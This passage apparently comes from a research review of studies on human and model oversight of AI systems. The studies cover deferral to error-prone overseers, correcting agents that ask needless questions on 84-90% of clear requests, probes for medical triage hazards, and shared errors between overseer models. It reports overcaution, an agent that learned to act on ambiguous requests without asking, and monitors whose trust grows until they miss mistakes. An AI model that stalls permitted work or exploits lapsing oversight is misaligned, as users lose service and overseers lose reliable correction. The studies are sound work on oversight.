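The loss penalizes all mistakes equally, so a wrong concept that leaves the diagnosis unchanged counts as much as a wrong diagnosis. The penalty for consulting the overseer is also the same for concepts and diagnoses, although Pugnana and colleagues expect concepts to be easier to correct than answers.

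#### The same error rate on concepts and answers

They tested the system on 1,000 artificial cases, 200 of them for testing, with simulated people who were right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. One version could consult the person only about concepts and another only about the answer. When consulting was so expensive that the system never asked, it gave the right answer about 83% of the time. These are the results when consulting was free:

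| Person's accuracy | Concepts only: share asked about | Concepts only: right answers | Answer only: share asked about | Answer only: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 58% | 82.1% | 4.5% | 84.1% |
| 60% | 3% | 82.9% | 0% | 82.2% |

Differences of two or three points are within the variation between runs, so a person who was wrong 20% or 40% of the time had little or no effect on accuracy through either channel. If she had overridden every answer, accuracy would have fallen to 80% or 60%. The system avoided this loss because it had learned how often she was wrong.

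The system kept the 42% of its concept judgments that had the highest confidence and referred the rest to the person who was 80% accurate. This raised concept accuracy from about 84% to 88% but didn't improve the answers. Similarly, the clinicians' edits to skin-lesion concepts had mostly failed to improve the diagnoses.

The system consulted the same person about very few answers, probably because of the separate training. If the readout learned from true concept values when to consult the person, it was right about 91% of the time during training, so consulting someone who was right 80% of the time would seldom have helped. In use, the readout received predicted concepts and was right only 83% of the time, so it probably consulted the person too rarely.

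A system that can ask a person about both concepts and answers can favor whichever she is better at. When the person was always right about concepts and right about 80% of answers, the full system reached 92.1%. When she was right 80% of the time about both, it reached 84.4%, about the same as asking only about answers.

These simulated people are easy to learn from because their mistakes are random and equally common in training and in use. If a radiologist became less accurate after the system was trained, for instance because she was tired, the system would still consult her just as often.

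#### Birds and everyday photographs

For the CUB birds, Pugnana and colleagues simulated people who always named the species correctly but made mistakes about concepts, based on the uncertainty that the original annotators had recorded. When the penalty for consulting people was low (λ of 0.05 or less), the system passed nearly every answer to the species expert. At higher penalties, the option to ask about concepts made little difference to performance. Concept accuracy leveled off at around 95%, and the researchers conclude that consulting error-prone people about concepts gave no advantage.

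This is weak evidence against correcting concepts in general, because the simulated people made mistakes about concepts but never about answers. Asking people about concepts could still help with individual birds. For one photograph of a sparrow, a person labeled five of the 112 concepts at the system's request, including some about parts of the bird that grass partly covered. She got some of the five wrong, but with her labels the system identified the right species, which it would otherwise have missed.

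The captions of two charts contradict this account. The caption for the bird chart describes people who are perfect on concepts but not on species, and the caption for CIFAR-10H, a set of everyday photographs, describes the reverse. The captions were probably swapped, since the bird data include people's doubts about concepts, while CIFAR-10H contains people's labels for whole images.

On CIFAR-10H, consulting people about both concepts and answers worked much better than consulting them about only one. The 16 concepts can't distinguish a deer from a cat, so even perfect concept values don't determine the answer. When there was no penalty for consulting, accuracy was 90.7% when the system could ask only about concepts, 91.9% when it could ask only about answers, and 98.4% when it could ask about both. The simulated people consulted about concepts were always right, while the answers came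 from real people who sometimes made mistakes.

### Agents that ask needless questions

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) compares several ways of correcting the same fault in language models. The agent receives a one-line request, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a list of three items, and must either act on an item or ask one question. Each request appears twice with identical wording, once with a list that makes it clear and once with a list that makes it ambiguous.

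Four of the five models studied asked a needless question on 84% to 90% of the clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so on 36%. Only these five of the 13 model families could be used. Most of the others always asked, never asked, or didn't follow the reply format.

A fixed rule with access to the right item stands in for the overseer. It flags each mistake and supplies the action the agent should have taken. An independent annotator who judged 60 episodes agreed closely with the rule (0.90, where 1 is complete agreement). The overseer's labels were therefore correct, so the experiments compare the side effects of right corrections and don't test what happens when corrections are wrong.

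#### Steering compared with an instruction

Zavattari and colleagues trained two simple classifiers, or *probes*, on the model's activations. One predicts whether the model is about to ask a question, and the other predicts whether the request is ambiguous. They steered the model only when the probes indicated that the request was clear and the model was about to ask a question anyway, and they changed the activations at a single token. For comparison, they told the model in its system prompt not to ask unnecessary questions.

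They tested both on Qwen2.5-3B with 200 new requests in each of three runs. A simulated overseer watched some of the episodes and stepped in when it saw a mistake:

| Overseer's interventions | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67 | 65 | 72 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 80 | 66 | 82 |
| Steering | 9 | 0 | 2 |

The instruction made the results worse in every run, sometimes only slightly, while steering removed most of the interventions. This differs from the earlier comparison on multiple-choice questions, where prompting was harmless and steering lowered accuracy. The detector probably explains much of the difference, because it almost never triggered steering on unrelated tasks. But the result comes from one instruction and one 3-billion-parameter model, and a larger model might follow the instruction better.

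Steering also replaced some harmless errors with more serious ones. Each run had about 100 ambiguous requests, and the number the agent acted on without asking rose from 8 to 11, from 6 to 8 and from 5 to 9. A needless question takes the user a moment to answer, but an agent that acts on the wrong draft could send it to someone.

The simulated overseer missed many of the remaining mistakes. Each correct episode it sees increases its trust, and it watches less as its trust grows. In the second run it never stepped in, although the agent still made 17 mistakes, so the correction would have looked perfect to anyone who judged it only by how often the overseer intervened.

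#### Changing the weights

Zavattari and colleagues also trained the corrections into the weights in two ways, with the same examples and settings. *Imitation training* could change every layer, while the *local edit* could change only the layers around the place where steering had worked (8 of 36 in Qwen). The local edit is a hybrid of the two channels because it learns from the overseer's corrected answers, as imitation training does, but uses measurements of the activations to determine which layers training can change.

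They set four conditions for success in advance. Interventions had to fall by at least half, and so did the overseer's *burden*,

(episodes watched + 2 × interventions) / all episodes

The agent could lose at most 10 of its roughly 100 useful questions on ambiguous requests, and at most 5 points on a short test of general ability.

| Model | Local edit | Imitation training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed 3 of 3 runs | Failed all 3: lost 11 to 14 useful questions |
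| gemma-2-2b | Failed its only run: stopped asking altogether | Passed its only run |
| OLMo-3-7B | Failed all 3: lost 12 to 15 useful questions | Passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Failed all 3: lost 51 to 92 useful questions | Passed 2 of 3: lost 15 useful questions in the other |
| Phi-4 | Passed 1 of 3: burden fell too little in the others | Passed 3 of 3 |

Imitation training was the safer choice in most models, but it damaged a separate behavior in Qwen. In 9 to 15 of 100 episodes, the trained agent asked a useful question, received an answer, and then asked again. The original model never did this. In the failed run with Mistral-Nemo, such repeated questions rose from 8 to 21.

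The local edit caused the most extreme failure. After it, gemma acted on all 100 ambiguous requests without asking, as well as on all 100 clear ones. Widening the edit shows how this happened:

- With 3 layers, gemma couldn't learn the corrections.
- With 8 to 12 layers, it learned never to ask.
- With 18 of its 26 layers, it learned to act on clear requests and keep asking about ambiguous ones.

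"Never ask" is a simpler rule than "ask only when the request is ambiguous" and takes less capacity to learn. A narrow edit meant to stop a model from asking about clear requests can therefore also stop it from asking about ambiguous ones. Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict from a model's activations which models would tolerate a local edit, but both of the prediction rules they wrote down in advance failed on new models. An overseer would have to make the edit and test it more than once, since Phi-4 passed in one run and failed in two.

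Phi-4's failures are partly due to how the study measured success. Its total mistakes fell by 61% to 91%, but monitoring made up most of its burden, and the simulated overseer was slow to cut back on it.

#### What wrong labels might do

The same set-up could test a mistaken overseer with one change, which Zavattari and colleagues did not try. Researchers could have the rule label some ambiguous requests as clear, then train both kinds of weight change and the steering probes on those labels. Both channels of one language model would then receive the same wrong corrections.

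Their results suggest that the damage could be hard to see. If the overseer wrongly believed that the agent never needs to ask questions, the version of gemma that stopped asking would look like a complete success to her, because she would count every useful question it dropped as a mistake avoided.

The overseer can also be right about a mistake and wrong about its cause. In 45% to 67% of episodes in an earlier version of the experiment, three models repeated a question that the user had already answered. The software had not shown them their own earlier question. Once it did, both models that the researchers retested stopped doing this. Training the models not to repeat questions would have changed their weights to fix a software fault, and might have stopped them from repeating a question when they had good reason to.

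### When the right information doesn't reach the answer

In four of the five models, the activations represented the request as clear even when the model asked a needless question about it, so an overseer who assumed that the model had misread the request would have been wrong. The exception was Phi-4, whose needless questions did go with real uncertainty about the request. Pushing the representation further towards "clear" removed at most 1 of 74 needless questions in Qwen and none of 76 in gemma. Changing the direction that predicted the decision to ask, at a single layer in each model, removed between 72% and 100% of needless questions across the five models.

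Feature labels could have led an overseer to the same wrong diagnosis. Gemma has sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "user choices" and "unclear or undetermined", which sound like the right ones to edit. Editing the group that contained them changed none of 78 decisions. Editing the ten features that best predicted whether the model would ask changed 7.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied a similar gap in medical triage. They gave two models 400 patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B recognized 65 of those 144 (45%). Steerling-8B, a language model with a bottleneck of 33,732 medical concepts, recognized 51 (35%).

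A probe trained on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases much better than Qwen's outputs did. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous case ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, was 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtract from this the 45% of hazards that Qwen's outputs caught and report a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. It is fairer to compare the probe and the outputs at the same false alarm rate. Qwen's outputs raised false alarms on about 16% of harmless cases, and at that rate a probe with this AUROC must catch at least 88% of the hazards.

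However, the probe's 98.2% may overstate how well the model represents danger, because the probe could have relied partly on who wrote each case. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only recognized which texts physicians had written would score about 83%.

#### Four ways to use the information

Basu and colleagues then tried to make the models report the hazards they had missed:

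| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Recognized hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Editing 20 hazard concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Editing 20 random concepts (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Turning up 20 sparse autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting activations at layer 22 (Qwen) | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Strong steering vector at layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

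The last two methods used the average difference between the activations for recognized and missed hazards. The concept results cover only the cases that physicians wrote.

All the edits were meant to make the model report real hazards, so the hazards it stopped reporting are side effects of corrections with the right aim. Editing the hazard concepts made the model miss more hazards than it helped the model catch, and editing random concepts worked about as well. The hazard concepts also worked best when turned off, although their names suggest turning them on. The gains therefore probably came from disturbing the model rather than from giving it information about a danger.

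Only the strong steering vector was clearly useful, with a net gain of 15 detected hazards, but it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. At a tenth of the strength, it corrected 5, while a random direction corrected 7.

The autoencoder result is a weak test of feature steering. Basu and colleagues trained their own autoencoder on only 62,662 tokens, and on average 1,455 of its features were active at once, so it hardly separated the activations into a few distinct concepts.

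Steering worked far better on the agents that asked needless questions than on the triage models, which may be partly because it was stronger. When Zavattari and colleagues moved the activations only as far as their average value in cases where the model acted, they removed just 12% to 20% of the needless questions in four models. They got the much larger effects by pushing well past that point. The task was also easier to steer, because the agent's choice depended on the first word of a one-line reply, whereas the triage models wrote up to 300 tokens of free text.

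Success at finding information inside a model is therefore a poor predictor of how well an edit will work. An overseer could use a probe to judge that an answer is wrong and then correct the answer directly, without relying on an internal edit to change it.

### Do internal readings reveal shared mistakes?

This approach works only if the internal reading is right when the answer is wrong. This condition matters most when one model oversees another, because two models that make the same mistake agree, and nobody gets a warning. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tests whether probes on activations share fewer mistakes than written answers do. The study didn't correct the models, so it concerns how an overseer finds errors, not what happens when she acts on them.

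They call it *false agreement* when two readers both accept a false claim. A reader can be a model's written answer or a probe on its activations. If the readers wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a check on outputs and a check on internal representations each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. A correlation of 0.28 between their errors raises this to 8.5%. From there, reducing each check's error rate to 15% would lower the shared error rate to 5.8%, while reducing the correlation to 0.18 would lower it only to 6.9%.

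Gorbett and colleagues compared written answers with probes across five datasets and 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. False agreement occurred on 13.3% of false claims with written answers and 9.1% with probes. The researchers adjusted the answers so that both methods accepted equally many claims. The probes did better entirely because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers (0.28 compared with 0.25). Reading activations would therefore give an overseer better information and help her avoid some wrong corrections, but a second overseer who also read activations would not be a more independent check than one who read written answers.

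#### Contradictions and consistent mistakes

An overseer can find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. An example from Gorbett and colleagues uses two claims, that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one is true, so a reader that accepts both is wrong about the false one. If two readers do this, they share a mistake, and the overseer can count such cases without comparing the numbers.

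The check misses cases where a reader accepts only the false claim in a pair, because those answers are wrong but consistent. If two readers both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the check finds the 6 and misses the other 4.

Shared mistakes were not reliably easier to find in the probes than in the written answers. After the adjustment, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared mistakes in written answers and 5% to 77% of those in probes, depending on the method and data. Probes trained on both claims of each pair seldom contradict themselves, so most of their mistakes are consistent. Training a probe to be consistent can therefore make it look more trustworthy while hiding its remaining mistakes.

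Choosing models from different developers helped little. It lowered the correlation between the errors of one type of probe from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to rank the claims that both readers accept by how likely they are to be shared mistakes. On familiar data, it scored 0.82 on the measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler method based on the probes' confidence, which needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes, scored 0.77. On new datasets, performance fell to between 0.64 and 0.66. Activations from one model were as useful as those from both, so the detector seems to judge the claims better rather than recognize a pattern in how the two models fail together.
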